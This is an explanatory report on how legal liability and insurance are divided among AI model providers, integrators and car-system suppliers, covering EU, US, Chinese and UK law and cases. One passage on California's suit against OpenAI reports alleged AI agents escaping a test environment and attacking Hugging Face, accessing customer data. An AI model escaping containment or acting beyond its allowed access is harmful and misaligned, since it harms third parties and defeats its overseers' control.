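| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. These delays matter because a person generally can't use a directive against a private company until the country has written it into national law. The new rules cover only products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.

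The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a member of the European Parliament argues for trying again and discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain. Lawmakers were split on the idea in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

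### How far liability reaches in American courts

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, so courts are working out how far up the chain existing law reaches. *Mobley v. Workday* is the most advanced of the main cases. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that discrimination law didn't apply to a software vendor.

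In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the central claims to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

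She gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the law didn't reach the vendor, it seemed nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because its product takes no part in the decision. A general-purpose model could fit either case. If a recruitment company instructs a model to reject older applicants, the model is being used much like the spreadsheet. If the company asks for the best candidates and the model favours younger ones because of its training, the provider looks more like Workday. But Workday built its tools for hiring, and a court might not find that employers had delegated anything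 to a provider they had never dealt with.

The order dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally or acted as an employment agency. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminates.

Later rulings made the same distinction between the vendor's technology and the employer's choices. In May 2025 the court let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. As Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the claim covers only people whose applications went through Workday's own AI features after the employer had switched them on, and excludes people screened only on criteria the employer chose. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

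On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a class action that could cover millions of applicants. It argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes for the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Character.AI runs an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Garcia accused Google of supplying the app's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either company was liable.

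A component maker can be liable if its component is defective, or if it was substantially involved in integrating a sound component into a defective product. A model provider might therefore avoid helping customers with their designs, even though its engineers may be the most likely to notice a dangerous design.

*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns harm that involved no integrator. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

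California filed the case on 16 November 2026, and no court has yet tested its allegations. The state accuses OpenAI of breaching a state unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety practices. It also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires a contract with OpenAI or a finished product.

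The state wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders may well matter more than the penalties.

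### Who answers for a car that drives itself

Chinese law treats a car that helps its driver differently from one that drives itself. On 13 February 2026 the country's top court published a guiding case, which sets a standard for other courts, about a driver who had used an assistance system. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that he had been drinking, bypassed the system's safety checks and slept in the passenger seat until the car stopped and blocked a road. A court convicted him of dangerous driving. The top court confirmed that the driver remains responsible, but because this was a criminal case without a crash, it doesn't settle what a carmaker or its supplier would owe an injured person.

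At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions and the driver has to take over when asked. *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* (Lu, 2026) describes trials at up to 80 km/h, on clear days and approved roads. Under rules from June 2025, the carmaker, as the integrator, bears the main responsibility while the system is active, even if another firm supplied the core technology. The driver is liable only for ignoring a request to take over. The carmaker may hold the records that show whether the system was active, so a driver could struggle to prove that the system failed.

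The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires each type of self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", the company that seeks authorisation for the car and answers for how it drives itself. This could be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, but it must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to meet its duties. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must still take over when properly asked. If someone is injured, an earlier law generally makes the car's insurer pay first and lets it reclaim the money from whichever firm was at fault. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

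Both countries spare the victim or the driver from having to work out which part of the car failed. The British approach can also place the regulatory duties on a core vendor that controls the driving. But assigning responsibility this way is easier for cars than for general-purpose AI. A regulator can authorise one type of car for stated conditions, whereas a single AI model may be part of thousands of products, too many to describe in one application for authorisation.

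### The firm best able to prevent harm

Many economists and lawyers would place liability on whichever firm can prevent the harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed this idea in 1970 and called that firm the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a scribe company can filter out invented examination findings for $50,000, while retraining the model to avoid them would cost $1 million. Making the scribe company liable gets the problem fixed at the lower cost. The same reasoning would make the provider liable for harm from hacking ability in a model's weights.

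*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law can sensibly hold a firm responsible for a risk only if the firm both knows about the risk and has control over it. In a layered product, there may be no such firm. The model's developer can't foresee every use, as with the AI scribe. The companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, and the bank or hospital using the product may know nothing about the model's weaknesses.

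Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, such as a bank, and give the other firms duties that match their knowledge and control. Microsoft funded the research and has a large stake in how the law divides responsibility, but the argument doesn't depend on who paid for it.

The choice of rule matters when both firms should act. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and the provider and the integrator can each halve whatever chance remains by spending $200,000. If both do so, the chance falls to 2.5%, and the expected loss plus the cost of prevention is $650,000. That total is $700,000 if only one acts and $1 million if neither does.

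| Who pays for the loss | Who takes precautions | Chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Provider only | 5% |
| The integrator | Integrator only | 5% |
| Each pays half | One of the two | 5% |
| A firm that skipped its precaution; otherwise the integrator | Both | 2.5% |

An equal split fails here, as it did for recall costs, because once one firm has acted, the other would keep only $125,000 of the $250,000 that its precaution saves. No other split works either, since both firms would need at least 80% of the saving to cover the $200,000 cost of their own precautions. The last rule succeeds because a firm that skips its precaution while the other acts bears the whole expected loss of $500,000.

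But that rule requires a court to know what precaution each firm should have taken. Duties set in advance can help. If the AI Act requires a provider to disclose a known weakness and an integrator to test for it, a court can check whether each did so. Reed Smith notes that compliance with mandatory safety requirements can also affect whether a product counts as defective under the new directive. The two legal tools therefore work better together than either alone, at least for risks regulators have thought of.

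### Whether legal rules have changed safety effort

There is little direct evidence on this for AI. The AI Act's high-risk duties and the new liability directive haven't yet applied, and no study appears to have compared providers' safety spending before and after the 2025 duties began. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the question either. In August it said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. California announced its investigation in September and sued in November, so the lawsuit can't have caused these changes, though fear of legal action may have contributed.

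A vendor that expects lawsuits may test more, but it also has a reason to keep the results from the integrators who need them. In May 2026 the court in the Workday case ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests of one tool confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom concludes that employers can't rely on a vendor's tests to defend their own decisions.

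The closest measured example comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a surge in liability risk for American companies that supplied materials to implant makers. Patenting of new implants fell compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting didn't change significantly. Congress gave such suppliers more protection from lawsuits in 1998. The study shows that putting liability on a core vendor can change what integrators are able to make, but it can't show whether implants became safer, because patents measure invention rather than safety. A model provider is less likely to abandon its customers, since it earns far more from them than most material suppliers earned from implants, but it could easily stop serving the riskiest ones.

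## Whether the market rewards a firm that accepts responsibility

A firm may accept more responsibility than the law requires if it expects customers to reward it. Two companies in China did so in 2026. Chinese law holds the driver responsible while a driver-assistance system is on, so the companies could have left the cost of crashes to drivers and their insurers, but each promised to pay for some crashes.

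One was BYD, a carmaker that develops its own driving system, God's Eye, so it is both core vendor and integrator. The other was Yinwang, a core vendor majority-owned by Huawei, which supplies the Qiankun driving system for other companies' cars.

### Two promises to pay for crashes

BYD (2026) announced on 28 May that it would pay for crashes in China if the car is at fault and the driver is using its city-navigation feature correctly. Yinwang followed on 22 June, as Huang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Smart Driving Arm Raises Qiankun ADS Advanced Package Price, Adds Benefits*.

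| | BYD | Yinwang |
|---|---|---|
| Features covered | City navigation | City navigation, motorway navigation and parking |
| Losses covered | Repairs, other people's property and injuries | Damage and injury to the owner and to others |
| Limit on payments | None | Probably some limit |
| Length | One year | One year, or three for packages bought from 1 July |
| Price to the driver | Free, but the system costs 12,000 yuan (about $1,800) as an option | Part of a package whose price rose from 12,000 to 15,000 yuan after subsidies |

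The entry for Yinwang's limit is uncertain. Gasgoo's *Two Companies Underwrite Risk, Industry Stays Silent* says its coverage mirrors BYD's. But Internet Info Agency's *Automakers Diverge on Liability Models Amid Rise of ADAS* (2026) reports that Yinwang raised the payout limit of an existing benefit, which implies that a limit remains. Huawei was already offering this kind of cover in 2025, according to Caixin's *Chinese Carmakers Roll Out Self-Driving Car Insurance as Drivers Fret Over Liability* (2025).

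BYD's promise excludes commercial vehicles, adaptive cruise control and motorway navigation. After a crash, the driver has to get a police report and notify both BYD and an insurer. BYD's engineers then decide whether the crash qualifies. If it does, BYD pays and the driver withdraws the insurance claim. The insurance news outlet Huibao Tianxia (慧保天下) points out in *比亚迪免费、无上限兜底智驾高阶功能风险* (2026) that nobody outside BYD supervises this decision and that BYD has published no criteria for it.

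Accounts differ on which crashes BYD has promised to pay for. BYD's announcement covers any at-fault crash that happens while the system is being used correctly. According to Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* (2026), BYD pays only when it attributes the crash to the driving system. If the system misses an obstacle and the driver brakes too late, BYD would pay under the first version but might not under the second.

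BYD was generous with its first claim. On 29 May, a day after the announcement, a Denza Z9GT using city navigation in Shenzhen scraped the car ahead. The owner braked during the collision, which triggered a request for her to take over. BYD confirmed by the next afternoon that it would pay. But a company has good reason to be generous with a small, widely publicized claim, so the case is a poor guide to how BYD would treat a disputed injury.

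Neither company can take on the driver's criminal liability or licence points, as Internet Info Agency (2026) notes. The driver therefore still has a strong reason to pay attention, even if somebody else covers the damage.

It is less clear who funds such schemes. Xue (薛, 2026), in *旧车险难兜新智驾 智驾兜底从“权益单”到“保单”待破局*, quotes someone who helped research and design them as saying that the carmaker pays and no insurer backs them. Huibao Tianxia found that some earlier schemes involved insurers. BYD pays under its own promise, and Yinwang apparently does too, though the carmakers that use its system might contribute.

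### Signal of quality or sales device

A promise to pay can signal quality because it costs more to a company with a worse product. Suppose crashes would cost the maker of a good driving system 100 yuan per car each year and the maker of a bad one 500 yuan. If the promise brings in 300 yuan of extra profit per car, only the first company gains by making it. Buyers could then reasonably conclude that a company that makes the promise has a good system.

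The closest thing to claims data comes from a Shanghai inspection centre that checks crashes for older schemes. Gasgoo's *SMVIC* (2026) reports that the centre's service covers 180,000 vehicles from three brands. In 2025 the centre issued just over 500 reports, and 95% of the claims, or about 475, succeeded. PICC, a large Chinese insurer, put the average loss in assisted-driving crashes that year at 47,000 yuan per vehicle. If each successful claim had cost that much, the total would have been about 124 yuan per covered vehicle.

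This estimate is rough because some of the 180,000 cars may have joined after 2025, which would raise the cost per car, and the older schemes have different terms. But even at five times the estimate, the promise would cost about 620 yuan per car, or 5% of what BYD charges for the system. A company with a mediocre system might pay that to increase sales, so the promise is a fairly weak signal of quality.

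The lack of a cap is probably the strongest part of the signal. A fault that caused hundreds of serious injuries could cost BYD far more than these averages suggest, and a company that seriously doubted its system would be reluctant to take that risk. But BYD has limited the risk by promising only a year of cover.

There is better evidence that the promise helps BYD sell its technology. BYD made a similar promise for automated parking in July 2025. According to China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted driving accidents*, BYD reports that use of the feature then rose from 21% to 93%, with accident rates close to zero. BYD made the 2026 promise while facing price pressure, slower demand at home and falling profits, according to *BYD Steps up Push of 'God's Eye' Assisted Driving System*.

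Yinwang's promise coincided with a price rise of 3,000 yuan, which Yinwang attributed to the cost of memory chips. At 124 yuan a year, three years of cover would cost 372 yuan, about an eighth of the increase, though Yinwang's costs could be higher because it covers more features than BYD. Buyers may therefore be paying for the promise.

Both promises look more like sales devices than signals of quality, but they can still improve safety, because a company that pays for crashes saves money by fixing the faults that cause them. The promises also encourage people to use the system more. If use of city navigation rose as much as use of parking did, crashes with the system on would rise more than fourfold unless the system became safer. The roads would become safer overall only if the system drives better than the people it replaces.

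### Why other carmakers held back

Huibao Tianxia counted at least 12 carmakers with earlier schemes. All of them charged the driver, though often only after a free first year. XPeng charges 239 yuan a year for up to 1 million yuan of cover, and Avatr covers up to 6 million yuan. Both pay only what remains after the owner's insurance has paid, according to Gasgoo's *The "Three Hurdles" of Smart Driving Insurance* (2026). One driver, whose scheme the article doesn't name, said his own insurance had to cover a minor scrape and the scheme would add only 500 yuan.

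The time limits in such schemes can be hard to apply. XPeng covers crashes up to five seconds after the driver switches off some features, but the Shanghai centre can time an impact only to within about three seconds. If the centre judged a claim under XPeng's rules, a crash four seconds after the feature went off could appear to have happened at seven seconds, and the driver would get nothing.

XPeng, NIO and Li Auto had not matched BYD's offer when Gasgoo compared the schemes. One reason Gasgoo gives is that BYD has more than 3.15 million cars with driver assistance, so it can spread the cost of a few bad crashes over many sales. Another is that most carmakers buy their systems from suppliers, so they would be guaranteeing another company's work without fully controlling how it fails.

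Yinwang's promise offers a way around this, because Yinwang is the core vendor and makes the promise directly to the driver. Its system is in more than 50 models from over 20 carmakers, according to Gasgoo's *Huawei Qiankun Hits 50 Partner Vehicle Models* (2026). If a carmaker's poor brakes contribute to a crash, Yinwang may have to pay. It therefore has a reason to check how each carmaker installs its system, while a supplier that only sells the carmaker a part may not.

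A model provider would find it much harder to copy this. Yinwang's customers all make cars, and a car's logs can show whether the system was on when it crashed. A provider would have to judge thousands of different products, often without being able to tell whether its model or the integrator caused the error.

### Mobileye's break with Tesla

Sometimes a core vendor thinks an integrator is using its technology dangerously. Mobileye supplied the camera technology for the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, and the two companies fell out publicly in 2016.

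Mobileye said in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had warned Tesla in May 2015 not to let drivers take their hands off the wheel without strict technical limits. It said Elon Musk then promised its chairman, Amnon Shashua, in person that Autopilot would require hands on the wheel. Tesla launched hands-free driving late that year anyway. Reuters could not verify that the exchanges took place, and Mobileye declined to provide further evidence (*Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling 'Hands-Free' Driving*, 2016).

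Tesla described the dispute as commercial. Its spokeswoman said Mobileye learned that Tesla was developing its own vision system and tried to make it stop, pay more and use Mobileye's products in future cars. When Tesla refused, Mobileye ended hardware support for future cars and implied that safety was the reason, according to Reuters' *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016). Tesla also said its cars warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

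Both accounts could be largely true. Even if Mobileye objected in 2015, it kept working with Tesla after the hands-free launch and announced the break only in July 2016, after a driver using Autopilot had died in a crash in May. That delay suggests its safety concerns alone weren't enough to make it leave. But Tesla's later changes suggest the concerns were reasonable. In September, Tesla announced an update that would temporarily lock out drivers who ignored warnings, and Musk said the update would probably have prevented the death.

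The Reuters reports give no figures for what the split cost either company. Tesla lost its supplier for future cars and had to rely on its own vision system. Mobileye lost a prominent customer and entered a public dispute that might have worried other customers. It recovered well enough for Intel to buy it for $15.3 billion the next year.

Short of leaving, a core vendor in this position can warn the integrator, write the limit into its assumptions of use or the contract, or build the limit into the technology. Building it in is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on the integrator keeping a promise. Mobileye could perhaps have designed a system that switched off when it got no signal from the steering wheel, although Tesla might then have stopped using Mobileye sooner.

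The threat to leave works only if the core vendor can afford to lose the customer. A supplier that earns 40% of its revenue from one carmaker could go bankrupt if it left, so it will probably write a warning letter and keep supplying the part. The letter may help the supplier in court, but it doesn't protect the driver. A supplier that earns 2% of its revenue from the carmaker can leave much more easily.

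Mobileye's departure also did little about cars already on the road, because it withdrew support only for future ones. A model provider could cut off a dangerous product the same day, unless the product runs on downloaded weights.

### What a supplier can afford to promise

Mobileye warns investors about the cost of recalls and warranty claims, and its accounts give an idea of how much it could afford to pay. In 2025 it had revenue of $1.9 billion from about 35.7 million systems, or roughly $53 per system. It made a net loss of $392 million, or an adjusted profit of $286 million excluding costs such as staff pay in shares.

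Suppose a hardware fault affected every system that Mobileye shipped that year and each repair cost $300. The bill would be $10.7 billion, more than five times Mobileye's revenue. Even if a contract made Mobileye responsible for all of it, carmakers would be left with most of the bill because Mobileye couldn't pay it. The cost would be far lower if a software update could fix the fault.

A supplier of cheap parts for expensive products can't credibly promise to cover every loss. Yinwang can make that promise more credibly because it charges far more for its system and Huawei backs it.

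### Why carmakers fear depending on Huawei

Carmakers once saw Huawei as a possible rival, and many now worry that they can't compete without it, according to Caixin's *Why China's Carmakers Fear Falling Behind Without Huawei* (2026). Huawei's car-technology business grew by 72% in 2025, to 45 billion yuan. It plans to spend 18 billion yuan on driving research in 2026, more than the other major Chinese suppliers combined. A carmaker that sells 200,000 cars a year would have to spend 90,000 yuan per car to match that.

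Huawei can work with a carmaker as an ordinary parts supplier, provide complete systems, or help decide what the car should be and how to sell it. The closest partnerships can pay off. Seres, which launched the Aito brand with Huawei in 2021, more than doubled its revenue the next year. But a carmaker that lets Huawei shape the product and the marketing may find that customers care more about Huawei's system than about the car, which makes the partnership hard to leave. Close ties don't guarantee sales either, and Avatr has struggled despite them.

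A carmaker's dependence on its supplier can improve or weaken safety. A carmaker that can't replace its supplier has little power to demand test results or reject a weak system. But a powerful supplier can also insist on safety measures that carmakers would rather skip, much as Google required handset makers to release security updates. The effect depends on whether the supplier expects to pay for failures, and Yinwang's promise gives it a reason to prevent them.

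Carmakers have alternatives to Huawei. Foreign carmakers' joint ventures in China tend to use Momenta, which is more flexible about how it works with them, and Horizon Robotics offers cheaper systems. Huawei is moving into that part of the market too. In November, its subsidiary Yinwang introduced a second brand, Xingchi, for mid-priced cars, and expects it in more than 10 new models next year, according to Yicai's *Huawei Launches New Assisted Driving Brand, Targeting China's Key Mid-Priced Car Market*.

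Li Auto and XPeng are developing their own systems. When one firm makes both layers, it keeps the whole benefit of preventing a crash and has no supplier to blame. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, combining the layers this way doubles the product's safety. It probably also made BYD's promise easier, since BYD can investigate a crash and change the chip, the software or the car without negotiating with anyone.

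But integration also removes an outside critic. Mobileye had the technical knowledge to object to hands-free driving and a reputation to protect. A company's own engineers may raise the same concern, but they can't take their product elsewhere, and the public may never hear about the objection. BYD, which built the system, also decides whether the system caused the crash.

### What insurers will cover

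Insurance could reward safety if insurers charged careful firms less. In 2026, many were excluding AI instead. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* describes optional exclusions that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced for 2026. They remove cover for injuries and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, and several major insurers have adopted them or similar wording.

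Insurance exclusions could affect both the AI vendor and the hospital. Professional insurance for technology companies often excludes losses from false outputs, so a vendor that promises to compensate a customer may have no insurance to pay with. A hospital's own policy may also exclude harm from another company's AI. These exclusions exist, though Honigman, a law firm that advises on these contracts, has an interest in emphasising the gap.

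An insurance exclusion applies equally to careful and careless firms. Suppose a scribe company with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and better medical review would halve that chance for $15,000. An insurer that covered the whole loss and priced it accurately could cut the premium by $25,000, so the company would pay for the review. Without insurance, the company can lose only its $1 million, so the review would reduce its expected loss by only $5,000, which is less than the review costs.

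Insurers can offer that discount only if they can estimate the risk. Chinese car insurers have had trouble doing so for assisted driving, a much narrower product than a general-purpose model. Xue found that leading insurers sold individual drivers no policy specifically for assisted driving, although carmakers and the makers of driving systems could buy some product-liability cover. Carmakers hold most of the data, and each software update makes past crashes a less reliable guide to future risk. An insurer of AI applications has the same problem when a provider changes its model, and must also deal with many more kinds of harm.

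Honigman advises customers to demand accuracy thresholds and proof that the vendor's insurance covers AI, but it doesn't describe insurers requiring particular safety work from integrators or model providers. Specialist AI policies are starting to appear, but few companies have bought them. An insurer covering a scribe company could reasonably require medical review, and one covering a model provider could require tests of the model before each update.
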